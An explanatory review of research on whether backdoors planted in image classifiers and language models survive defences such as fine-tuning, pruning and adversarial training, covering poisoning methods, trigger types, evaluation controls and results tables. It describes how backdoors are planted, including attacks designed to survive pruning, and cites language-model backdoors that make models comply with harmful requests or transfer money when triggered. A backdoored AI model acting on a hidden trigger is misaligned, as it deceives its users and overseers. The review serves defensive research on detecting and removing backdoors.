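# Do Backdoors Persist in Deep Networks After Robustness Training? How Feature-Space Analyses Test It

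## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to persist

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a neural network during training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a small pattern in the corner of an image, a slight distortion of the whole image, or a phrase in a text prompt. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. The risk exists because many users pay someone else to train their networks, or download trained weights and adapt them.

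People try to remove a suspected backdoor by training the network further or by removing parts of it, and several methods bring the trigger's success rate close to zero. But a low success rate doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone or has only stopped responding to that one trigger. Researchers try to find out by examining the network's internal representations, often called its features. Understanding their results requires knowing what a representation is, how a backdoor gets into it, and what it would mean for the backdoor to be gone.

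### From input to representation

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the input, which for an image is its pixel values. Each number in $a_i$ is the activation of one neuron, and $a_i$ as a whole is the input's representation at layer $i$. The last layer turns the final representation into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

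Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends only on a small region of the layer below and many neurons share one set of weights, called a filter. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers tend to respond to shapes that combine them. Language models also stack layers, but they keep a separate representation for every token (a word or piece of a word) and predict the next token from the representation at the last position.

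During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct labels and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody assigns a job to any layer or neuron, so finding out which ones produce a given behaviour takes investigation.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The standard attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker stamps a pattern on a small share of the training images, changes their labels and lets training run as usual.

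The running example is a version of it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) put a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in the lower right corner of 5% of the training images and relabelled them all as class 0, the airplanes. Their trained ResNet-18 classified 94.04% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 99.99% of images with the checkerboard to class 0. A clean network with the same architecture, trained without the poisoned images, classified 95.07% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 0.57% of images with the checkerboard to class 0. The backdoor lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a buyer with no clean network for comparison would have no reason to notice it.

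This works because training treats a poisoned example like any other. When a frog with a patch is labelled "airplane" (class 0), the frog's features favor an answer that training penalizes, and the patch is the only thing all the relabelled images share. Training therefore strengthens the weights that connect the patch to class 0. Ordinary photographs do not contain the patch, so the connection barely reduces accuracy on them.

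Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one doing the official task and one detecting the trigger, with a final stage that lets the second override the first. The customer specifies the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and must make a single set of weights do both jobs. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they found filters in the first layer that seemed devoted to the trigger. In a detector of traffic signs, where the trigger was a sticker that appeared at many sizes and angles, they found no such filters, but they did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, take such neurons as a sign that networks have spare capacity for an attacker to use.

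An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully computed change that makes a network err. Unlike a backdoor, it exploits a weakness that nobody planted. A search for inputs that fool a defended model can find both backdoor triggers and adversarial examples, which can make it hard to tell them apart.

### Kinds of trigger

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, sort 20 attacks on image classifiers by whether the trigger is visible, whether it covers the whole image, whether it is the same for every image and whether the poisoned images keep their true labels. The kinds that matter here are these:

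- A patch is a small pattern at a fixed place, as in the running example.
- A blended trigger is a second image or a noise pattern mixed faintly into the whole picture.
- A warping trigger bends the picture slightly and adds no pattern at all; the best-known attack of this kind is WaNet.
- An input-specific trigger is different for every image, usually because a second network generates it.
- A clean-label attack leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct and alters only the images, so a person checking the data finds no mislabelled examples. The trigger itself can still be a patch.
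- A text phrase does the same work in a language model. The developers of the Gaperon models deliberately planted a harmless one, a three-word Latin sequence that switches the output from English to French.

### The defences in brief

Fine-tuning means training the network further on a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples. The defender hopes that this will change the weights enough to remove the backdoor, but clean examples contain no trigger, so they don't directly train the network to ignore it.

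Pruning deletes neurons. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and removes the least active neurons first until accuracy starts to drop. The defender removes these neurons because those that are inactive on clean images may respond to the trigger. Fine-pruning adds fine-tuning afterwards.

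For each training input, adversarial training searches for a change that makes the model err, then trains the model to answer correctly despite that change. The change must stay within a set limit, such as a maximum shift per pixel. The method was originally designed to protect against adversarial examples. Its search may never include a backdoor trigger that exceeds the limit.

Developers use safety training to shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward preferred behaviour. They may also write prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. This is also called adversarial training, although it involves no limit on pixel changes.

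### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose a defender has applied one of these methods to the CIFAR-10 model. "The backdoor persists" could then mean any of the following:

- The trigger still works: patched frogs still come out as airplanes.
- The trigger fails, but the backdoor returns with little effort, for instance after brief training on a handful of patched images.
- The defended model's representations of patched images still resemble those of the backdoored model.
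- Some mechanism inside the model still carries the behaviour, in the sense that interfering with that mechanism changes what the trigger does or could do.

People slide from one of these to another, and the evidence does not always slide with them.

A backdoor can be easy to restore even after its trigger has stopped working. Min and colleagues applied several defences to the running example, and one of them, a fine-tuning method called FST, cut the patch's success rate to 0.78%. They then trained the defended model for five more epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, five of which carried the patch, and the rate rose to 100%. The clean twin's rate was only 0.20% after the same treatment, so something from the original poisoning had evidently remained in the defended model.

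However, a model that never had a backdoor can also learn one quickly, so a backdoor's easy return isn't proof that it persisted. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) trained language models on five poisoned examples. A model whose backdoor they had suppressed to 0% returned to 100% after one epoch. The base model, which had never had the backdoor, was still at 0% after one epoch but reached 100% after two. The evidence for a leftover backdoor is therefore the one-epoch difference, which a measurement taken only after the second epoch would have missed. Min and colleagues similarly found that the attack success rate of a clean CIFAR-10 model also rose significantly when they used ten patched images instead of five.

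The same caution applies when the attacker changes the input rather than the weights. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. On CIFAR-10, the altered triggers succeeded 94% of the time against defended models but also 85% of the time against clean ones, so an attacker could have achieved most of that success without a backdoor.

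*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) infers from quick re-poisoning that pruning leaves the backdoor's structure in the weights. This may well be right, but the inference needs a clean model as a baseline, and the paper compared an undefended model with three defended ones.

Comparing activations gives a different kind of evidence, since it requires no retraining. Zhu and colleagues picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and scored how closely their activations in a defended model match those in the backdoored model. A clean model scores 0 on this scale and the backdoored model scores 1. Scores stayed high in models whose triggers had almost stopped working. FST, the defence from the running example, did notably badly on this measure, and they suggest this is because it mainly resets the final layers. The earlier layers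 can then represent the patch almost as before, even though the later layers no longer turn that representation into the label "airplane".

Resemblance alone also does not establish a working mechanism, because a network can register a trigger without doing anything harmful. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models that use software tools. The backdoors made a model first print a phrase acknowledging the trigger and then carry out an action such as transferring money. In three models they trained away the action but kept the acknowledgement, and the models still printed the phrase every time. This result is expected, since the models were trained to produce it, but it shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. They also planted a second backdoor on top of an existing one. In about 19%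 of 115 such experiments, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. The usual measure would count the original attack as failed in these cases, even though its trigger could still activate a backdoor.

Finally, a backdoor mechanism can be active where a test of representations finds nothing. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied the Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch to French. The model had undergone no defence, and the trigger worked nearly 99% of the time. At each layer they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell French from English. Through most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the triggered text as English although the model was about to answer in French, so a defender who relied on them would have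 found no sign of the backdoor there. When the researchers corrupted the activations at the last token position, at any layer, the switch to French disappeared. The corruption also damaged the model's other abilities, as one would expect, because the whole next-token prediction passes through that position. The experiment therefore shows that the signal travels through that position but does not isolate it.

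A backdoor is usually called dormant when its original trigger no longer works but a usable mechanism remains. Showing that a backdoor is dormant requires evidence of both conditions.

### What "deeply embedded" can mean

"Depth" also has several meanings in writing about backdoors. Sometimes it means resistance to removal. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses "deeper" in this sense to describe attacks on released weights that are harder to erase. This usage does not indicate which layers are involved.

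Depth can also mean position in the sequence of layers. In this sense, a single backdoor can be both early and late, because the model may recognise the trigger many layers before the output changes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that the Gaperon models assemble the Latin trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Kulumba and colleagues put this step at layers 3 to 7 of 32, and attribute about 63% of the causal effect on the output to a component of the last layer.

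Much of the apparent disagreement between papers about where a backdoor sits comes from their addressing different questions. *Plato's Form* (2026) cites earlier work that places language-model backdoors mainly in the intermediate layers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) studies backdoors that activate when someone compresses a model's weights to lower precision. It reports the largest suppression from changing the last six of 18 blocks, but it also used a stronger correction for that group. Where a repair works best is a third question, and the answer depends partly on the type of trigger. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) estimated the average shift that a trigger causes in an image classifier's representations and subtracted it at one of five points in the network. For WaNet, the subtraction worked best after the second block and poorly at the two earlier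 points, while for some other triggers an earlier correction worked.

The last meaning concerns which weights hold the backdoor. Fu and Gao planted theirs through LoRA, a method that freezes a language model and trains small add-on matrices beside its existing ones. By construction, the backdoor lies entirely within these add-ons, which make up less than 1% of the parameters but sit in every layer, with 168 of them in the smallest model tested. Deleting them all removes the backdoor completely, along with whatever useful skill they were meant to supply. Editing them to block the trigger cut its success rate to zero, but five examples brought it back. How hard the backdoor is to remove therefore depends on whether the defender can do without the add-ons.

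## Setting up the test: comparison models, measures and controls

From the outside, a defended model that ignores its trigger looks just like a model that never had a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues write this out formally. Take an ordinary image $x$ with correct label $y$, the same image with the trigger added, $x_\xi$, and the target class $t$. The clean model $f_C$, the backdoored model $f_A$ and the defended model $f_D$ then behave as follows:

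$$f_C(x)=y,\quad f_C(x_\xi)\neq t$$
$$f_A(x)=y,\quad f_A(x_\xi)=t$$
$$f_D(x)=y,\quad f_D(x_\xi)\neq t$$

The lines for the clean and the defended model are the same, so a tester can find evidence that a backdoor persists only by comparing the defended model with models whose history they know.

### The comparison models

| Model | How to make it | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | Train on poisoned data and apply no defence | The trigger never worked in the first place |
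| Defended model | Apply the defence to the backdoored model | Nothing: this is the model under test |
| Clean twin | Repeat the training without the poison | The trigger would cause the same error in any network |
| Defended clean twin | Apply the same defence to the clean twin | The defence would change any network in the same way |
| Exactly purified model | Fine-tune the backdoored model on triggered images with correct labels | The test flags every model with a poisoned past |

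Only someone who planted the backdoor can build the whole set of controls, which are meant for research on defences. A buyer with one suspicious model cannot run most of them.

Attacks sometimes fail, so researchers need to check that the backdoored model responds to its trigger. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained eleven CIFAR-10 networks with the warping trigger WaNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes a training run's random choices. In eight networks the trigger worked on 94% to 99% of images. In the other three it worked on 37%, 64% and 75%, although their accuracy on ordinary images was normal. A researcher who trained a single network would have had a better than one-in-four chance of testing a defence on a backdoor that was already weak. This is one reason to repeat the whole procedure, including the poisoning, with several seeds.

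To make a strict clean twin, the tester repeats the training run with the same seed and swaps each poisoned image for its unmodified original. But BackdoorBench, the toolkit that Min, Zhu and Xu all used, does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues put up to ten poisoned images among the 50,000 and accepted a twin only if the trigger worked on less than 5% of test images. With ten poisoned images, the blended trigger worked 11% to 16% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in networks that had never seen it, but a twin with one poisoned image met the 5% limit.

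Researchers often leave out the defended clean twin. Xu and colleagues audited six papers, including those that introduced fine-pruning and BackdoorBench, and found that none had tested its defences on a never-poisoned model. Without that control, it is easy to attribute any accuracy the defended model loses to the removal of the backdoor. One of the defences they tested, I-BAU, trains the model to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. It lowered the accuracy of models with a patch backdoor by 3.85 percentage points on average, and that of their clean twins by 5.70. The twins had no backdoor to remove, so removal alone can't explain the loss in the backdoored models.

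The damage to clean models also varies widely between studies. Xu's clean twins lost only 0.33 points after NAD, a defence that fine-tunes a model while matching its activations to those of an already fine-tuned copy. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which covers several datasets and architectures, clean models lost 20 to 31 points on average after NAD or I-BAU.

Internal measurements need the same control. A defence that rearranges the representations of any network will make the defended model look less like the backdoored one, whether or not it affects the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues set the zero point of their resemblance scale using a clean model that had undergone no defence, so the scale cannot separate changes to the backdoor from this general rearrangement.

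The last comparison model comes from Min and colleagues, who fine-tuned the backdoored model on images that carried the real trigger but had correct labels. They call this exact purification. It requires knowing the trigger, which an ordinary defender doesn't. The model is a useful control because it was poisoned like the others but then trained directly to ignore the trigger. If a persistence test flags even this model, the test may be detecting traces of the earlier poisoning rather than a usable backdoor. In Min and colleagues' retraining test, the exactly purified models kept a low attack success rate. This doesn't prove that exact purification erases every trace of the backdoor, since a model could also learn to suppress a mechanism it still contains.

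### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, counting only images that do not already belong to it:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbf{1}\left[f(T(x_i))=t\right]$$

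Here $T$ adds the trigger, $M$ is the number of test images outside the target class, and the bracketed term is 1 when the model predicts $t$ and 0 otherwise. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) restricts the test inputs similarly, so that the rate reflects the trigger's effect rather than how often the target answer occurs anyway.

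The restriction makes a large difference on CIFAR-10. The test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are airplanes, the target class in the running example. That leaves 9,000 images to stamp with the patch, so an ASR of 1% means that the network classifies 90 of them as airplanes. If the tester left the airplanes in, a clean network that recognises 95% of them would score 950 "successes" for correct answers, and its ASR would be about 10% with no backdoor.

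A model with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered images. After a defence, it may label a patched image of a frog as a deer, which counts as neither an attack success nor a recovery. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) calls this triggered accuracy and reports it alongside a "label flip rate", the share of triggered inputs that flip to the target. Subtracting both robust accuracy and ASR from 100% gives the share of triggered images that receive some third label. Wu and colleagues found that this share grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with 10 to Tiny ImageNet with 200.

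Every ASR needs a baseline, because clean networks also mistake some patched frogs for airplanes. In the running example, the clean network's 0.57% is about 51 images in 9,000, and the 0.78% left after FST is about 70. If the errors were independent, chance alone could produce a gap this large between two equally good networks. Differences between training runs can be larger. Across the eleven clean twins that Xu and colleagues trained for WaNet, the rate ranged from 0.73% to 1.78%, or roughly 66 to 160 images. The FST result therefore shows only that the patch works about as badly as it would on a clean network.

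The baseline can be much higher in language models, where the attack's target is often behaviour that the model sometimes shows anyway. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one setting, the attack aimed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The poisoned model complied with 89% of them with the trigger and 18% without it, and the paper attributes the 18% to the model's ordinary behaviour. A defence that reduced the triggered rate to 18% would therefore have removed all of the trigger's measurable effect, even though 18% looks like a partial failure.

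Sometimes a tester sees no successes at all. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of zero hits in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)\approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. With zero hits on 9,000 images, the 95% upper limit is about 0.033%, but with zero hits on 100 prompts, a common size for language-model tests, it is 3%. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who could send 1,000 prompts would succeed about 30 times.

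Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has yet observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. For a backdoor, the limit applies only to the trigger tested, on inputs like those in the test. It does not cover an altered trigger, or the same trigger after further training.

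### Choices that decide the outcome

BackdoorBench gives researchers a common set-up for these measurements. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They used four image datasets and four architectures: three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They report 11,492 attack-defence pairings in total. Defences based on fine-tuning receive 5% of the training data as clean examples (2,500 images for CIFAR-10).

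Testing a defence against only one type of trigger can make it look more effective than it is. Using BackdoorBench on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as cleared when its ASR fell to 5% or less. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD cleared the backdoor with a patch trigger in all 33 runs. Against four other triggers, including the blended one, they succeeded in only one of 69 runs.

Wu and colleagues found that most defences that filter suspicious examples out of the training data were less effective at higher poisoning rates, since they missed more poisoned examples. For defences based on fine-tuning, however, the remaining ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a clean-label attack. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, so fine-tuning had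 little to correct and barely changed the weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network more. Results at one poisoning rate therefore don't reliably predict results at another.

The accuracy lost to a defence also depends on how much clean data the defender has. When Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a network with no backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.79 points if the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points if the defender had all of it. Two papers can therefore report different accuracy losses for the same defence if their defenders have different amounts of clean data.

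The attacker's training schedule is easier to overlook. Training usually ends with a phase in which the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, shrinks towards zero. For WaNet and two other attacks, BackdoorBench shortened the training run but kept the original learning-rate schedule, so the rate never fell. Fine-tuning then raised the accuracy of these models and their clean twins by finishing their training. The schedule also affected backdoor removal. When Xu and colleagues trained patch-backdoored networks without the final reduction, the three defences that had removed the backdoor in all 33 runs did so in only 15.

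Testers must also decide how much accuracy a defence may sacrifice. BackdoorBench combines both measures in a defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{Acc}})+1}{2}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the drops in ASR and in clean accuracy. A defence that cuts ASR from 100% to 0% but loses 40 points of accuracy scores 0.8, as does one that cuts ASR from 100% to 40% and loses no accuracy. These outcomes are very different when the question is whether the backdoor persists, so ASR and clean accuracy should also be reported separately. A minimum accuracy is also necessary, because a network so damaged that it no longer responds to its input won't respond to the trigger either. An early version of Xu's pruning code produced networks with 10% accuracy, which is chance level on CIFAR-10, and their success criterion initially counted these as successful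 removals. They now require a defended image classifier to stay within 20 points of its accuracy before the defence.

Finally, the result depends on whether the attacker knew the defence. An attacker who expects the defender to prune neurons that are inactive on clean images can try to make the backdoor use neurons the network also needs to classify clean images. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. A defence tested only on older, fixed attacks may fail against one designed to defeat it.

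### What a review of 183 papers found

Most published tests fall short of this standard. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. About 73% evaluated their defences only on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021, and most tests used visible triggers and changed labels.

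Reporting was also incomplete. Fewer than half the papers gave clean accuracy, about 5% gave running times, and only nine measured how stealthy the attacks were. Many did not report how well the attack worked before the defence was applied, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of defended clean models and repeating each experiment.

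They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Good results on easy data often did not carry over to harder data. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, combined a near-zero ASR with useful accuracy (about 71%). On CIFAR-100, however, networks trained with Metasift had an average accuracy of 9% to 13%. NAD, one of the better defences on the two smaller datasets, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, while the average ASR was about 50%. An ASR from such a network has little meaning, because a network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise.

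Their runs without any poisoning support including a clean network given the same defence as a comparison. Across the four architectures, clean networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with no defence, 39.6% after I-BAU and 68.3% after NAD. They also repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of them, so a single run could make the same defence look like a success or a failure.

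In these experiments, Abad and colleagues ran every defence at its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are. Settings can have a large effect. In one set of 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a patch backdoor, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning cleared the backdoor in all 14 at a learning rate of 0.05 but in none at 0.01. Some of the failures on ImageNet-1K may therefore come from the settings rather than the methods.

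## What fine-tuning and pruning do to a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning data never shows the model a trigger, so whatever fine-tuning does to a backdoor is a side effect. A short calculation shows what that side effect depends on. Let $L_c$ be the model's loss (its average error) on clean examples, and $L_b$ its loss on triggered examples labelled with the target class, so that a low $L_b$ means a working backdoor. The gradients $g_c$ and $g_b$ are the directions in which the weights $\theta$ would have to move to raise each loss fastest. One step of fine-tuning at learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta-\eta g_c$, and if the step is small,

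$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_b\cdot g_c$$

Training on clean data weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, because $g_b\cdot g_c$ is then negative and $L_b$ rises. It leaves the backdoor unchanged if the gradients are at right angles, and strengthens it if they point roughly the same way.

### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor alone

Liu and colleagues argued in 2018 that fine-tuning on clean data often does not change the weights that implement a backdoor. Their networks used ReLU, a function that outputs zero for any negative input. Suppose a neuron outputs zero on every clean image and becomes active only when the trigger is present. The slope of ReLU is zero for those clean images, so the weights leading into the neuron receive no gradient. The weights leading out of it also receive no gradient, because their gradient is proportional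 to the neuron's output. Fine-tuning therefore leaves all these weights unchanged unless it uses weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor by very different amounts in three networks. In a speech recogniser with a noise trigger, it lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%. In a traffic-sign detector with a sticker trigger, where any wrong answer counted as a success, the rate fell only from 99.1% to 92.1%. In a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, it fell from 100% to 0%. Activation plots of the face recogniser had shown neurons that responded to the trigger but stayed inactive on clean faces. Evidently, such neurons in one layer don't preserve a backdoor if fine-tuning can change other weights that connect the trigger to the output.

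### Larger steps, flatter minima and a new last layer

The approximation above holds only for small steps, and larger ones can have different effects. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 networks for 50 epochs on 5% of the training data. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, a patch trigger still worked 93.31% of the time after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005, but only 3.09% of the time after fine-tuning at 0.01. Clean accuracy was about 97% in both cases. On CIFAR-10, the same increase in learning rate lowered a blended trigger's success rate from 58.30% to 8.48% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

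To see why, they tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between those of a backdoored network and its fine-tuned version. The clean loss stayed level throughout, while the ASR fell to nearly zero. Backdoored and backdoor-free networks can therefore be equally good on clean data, and whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor depends partly on how far it moves the weights. Moving them further can reduce accuracy. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, fine-tuning a patch-backdoored network at a learning rate of 0.005 cut its accuracy from 89.65% to 73.27%, and a rate of 0.01 cut it to 51.38%.

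FT-SAM changes the direction of the steps as well. It fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L_c(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, FT-SAM shifts the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the clean loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This leads to a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Pham and colleagues suggest that this affects backdoors because ordinary backdoor training tends to produce neurons with unusually large weights, which FT-SAM shrinks. If so, FT-SAM depends on the backdoor having such neurons, but they could be in any layer.

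FST, short for feature shift tuning, makes a stronger assumption about location. It replaces the last layer's weights with random ones, then trains the whole network on clean data while penalising any similarity between the new last layer $w$ and the old one $w_0$:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ L_c(\theta,w)+\lambda\,\langle w,w_0\rangle\quad\text{with } \|w\| \text{ held fixed}$$

The old last layer converted the trigger's representation into a high score for the target class. The new one must point in a different direction, so the earlier layers have to adjust their features to fit it. This adjustment is meant to break the link between the trigger's features and the target class. But the objective doesn't require the earlier layers to stop detecting the trigger, which is consistent with the high resemblance scores that Zhu and colleagues measured after FST.

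### Pruning the quiet neurons

If fine-tuning cannot change neurons that are inactive on clean data, a defender can delete them first. Fine-pruning removes the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer one at a time, then fine-tunes the remaining network. In the original experiments, pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by 4%.

Liu and colleagues saw roughly three phases in the pruning. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next responded mainly to the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer had been removed. Further pruning removed neurons the network needed for its normal task. A defender without the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, so the stopping rule relies on the backdoor neurons being less active on clean inputs than the useful ones.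 Pruning alone cut the ASR to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

They then designed an attack against their own defence. The attacker trains the backdoor into the neurons that clean inputs already use and leaves the others idle as decoys, which pruning removes first. In the face recogniser, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech recogniser, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack.

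The decoys don't protect against the fine-tuning that follows, because fine-tuning on clean data updates the neurons that the backdoor shares with the normal task. After full fine-pruning, the ordinary backdoors had success rates of 0%, 2% and 29%, and the backdoors built to resist pruning had 0%, 0% and 37%. The 29% and 37% are for traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2%. These were strong results for 2018, but they cover only three kinds of trigger and networks with at most a few convolutional layers relevant to the defence.

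### Pruning the sensitive neurons, and copying a cleaner model

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) ranks neurons by sensitivity instead of silence. It looks for small changes to the neurons' weights that damage clean accuracy as much as possible. In a backdoored network, such changes tend to push clean images into the target class, because the backdoor provides an easy route there. ANP then learns a mask $m$ with one value between 0 and 1 per neuron:

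$$\min_{m}\Big[\mu L_c(m)+(1-\mu)\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}L_c(m+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $m_i$ multiplies the weights of neuron $i$, $\delta_i$ is the worst-case disturbance to it, and $\mu$ balances normal accuracy against resistance to disturbance. The full method also disturbs the neurons' biases. The defender deletes neurons whose mask values $m_i$ fall below a threshold. This works in any layer, but it assumes that the backdoor depends on a limited set of easily activated neurons.

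Neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains a backdoored network without pruning it. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data and uses it as a teacher. At several layers, the algorithm sums the squared activations of all the filters at each image position to map where that layer responds. It then trains the original network to classify clean images correctly and to match the teacher's maps. The method assumes that the backdoor distorts these maps at intermediate layers and that fine-tuning the teacher has already reduced the distortion. In Pham and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, NAD cut the attack success rate to 1.21% for a patch trigger but left it at 22.29% for a blended one. A blended trigger covers the whole image, so a map of positions may carry little information about it.

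### The same defences against six backdoors

In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested several of these defences and a new one, labelled "latent shift" in the table, on the same backdoored networks. They poisoned 10% of the training data and gave each defender 5% of it as clean examples. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

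| Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | FT-SAM | FST | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 10.9 |
| Trojan (small image, transparent background) | 100.0 | 2.1 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 80.3 | 1.0 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 14.0 | 91.1 | 4.5 | 36.2 | 1.7 |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| IAB (input-specific) | 98.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
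| LIRA (learned, nearly invisible) | 100.0 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| *Average clean accuracy* | 93.7 | 93.5 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 92.2 |

Whether a backdoor survived depended on the attack, the defence and the dataset. The patch remained fully effective after fine-pruning and FST, but ANP nearly eliminated it. The Trojan trigger survived ANP completely but failed after fine-pruning. FT-SAM reduced the patch's success rate to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 100% on GTSRB.

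The same type of attack and the same defence can give different results in different studies. Fine-pruning cleared the patch in all of Xu and colleagues' main runs but had no effect on Iwahana and colleagues' patch, a picture of a sunflower. FST also failed completely on the sunflower patch, although it cut the attack success rate of the checkerboard patch in the running example to 0.78%. The triggers, poisoning rates and settings differed. The learning rate may explain much of the fine-pruning result. Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.01 after pruning, and plain fine-tuning at that rate cleared none of Xu's 14 patch-backdoored networks in one comparison.

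### Estimating what the trigger does

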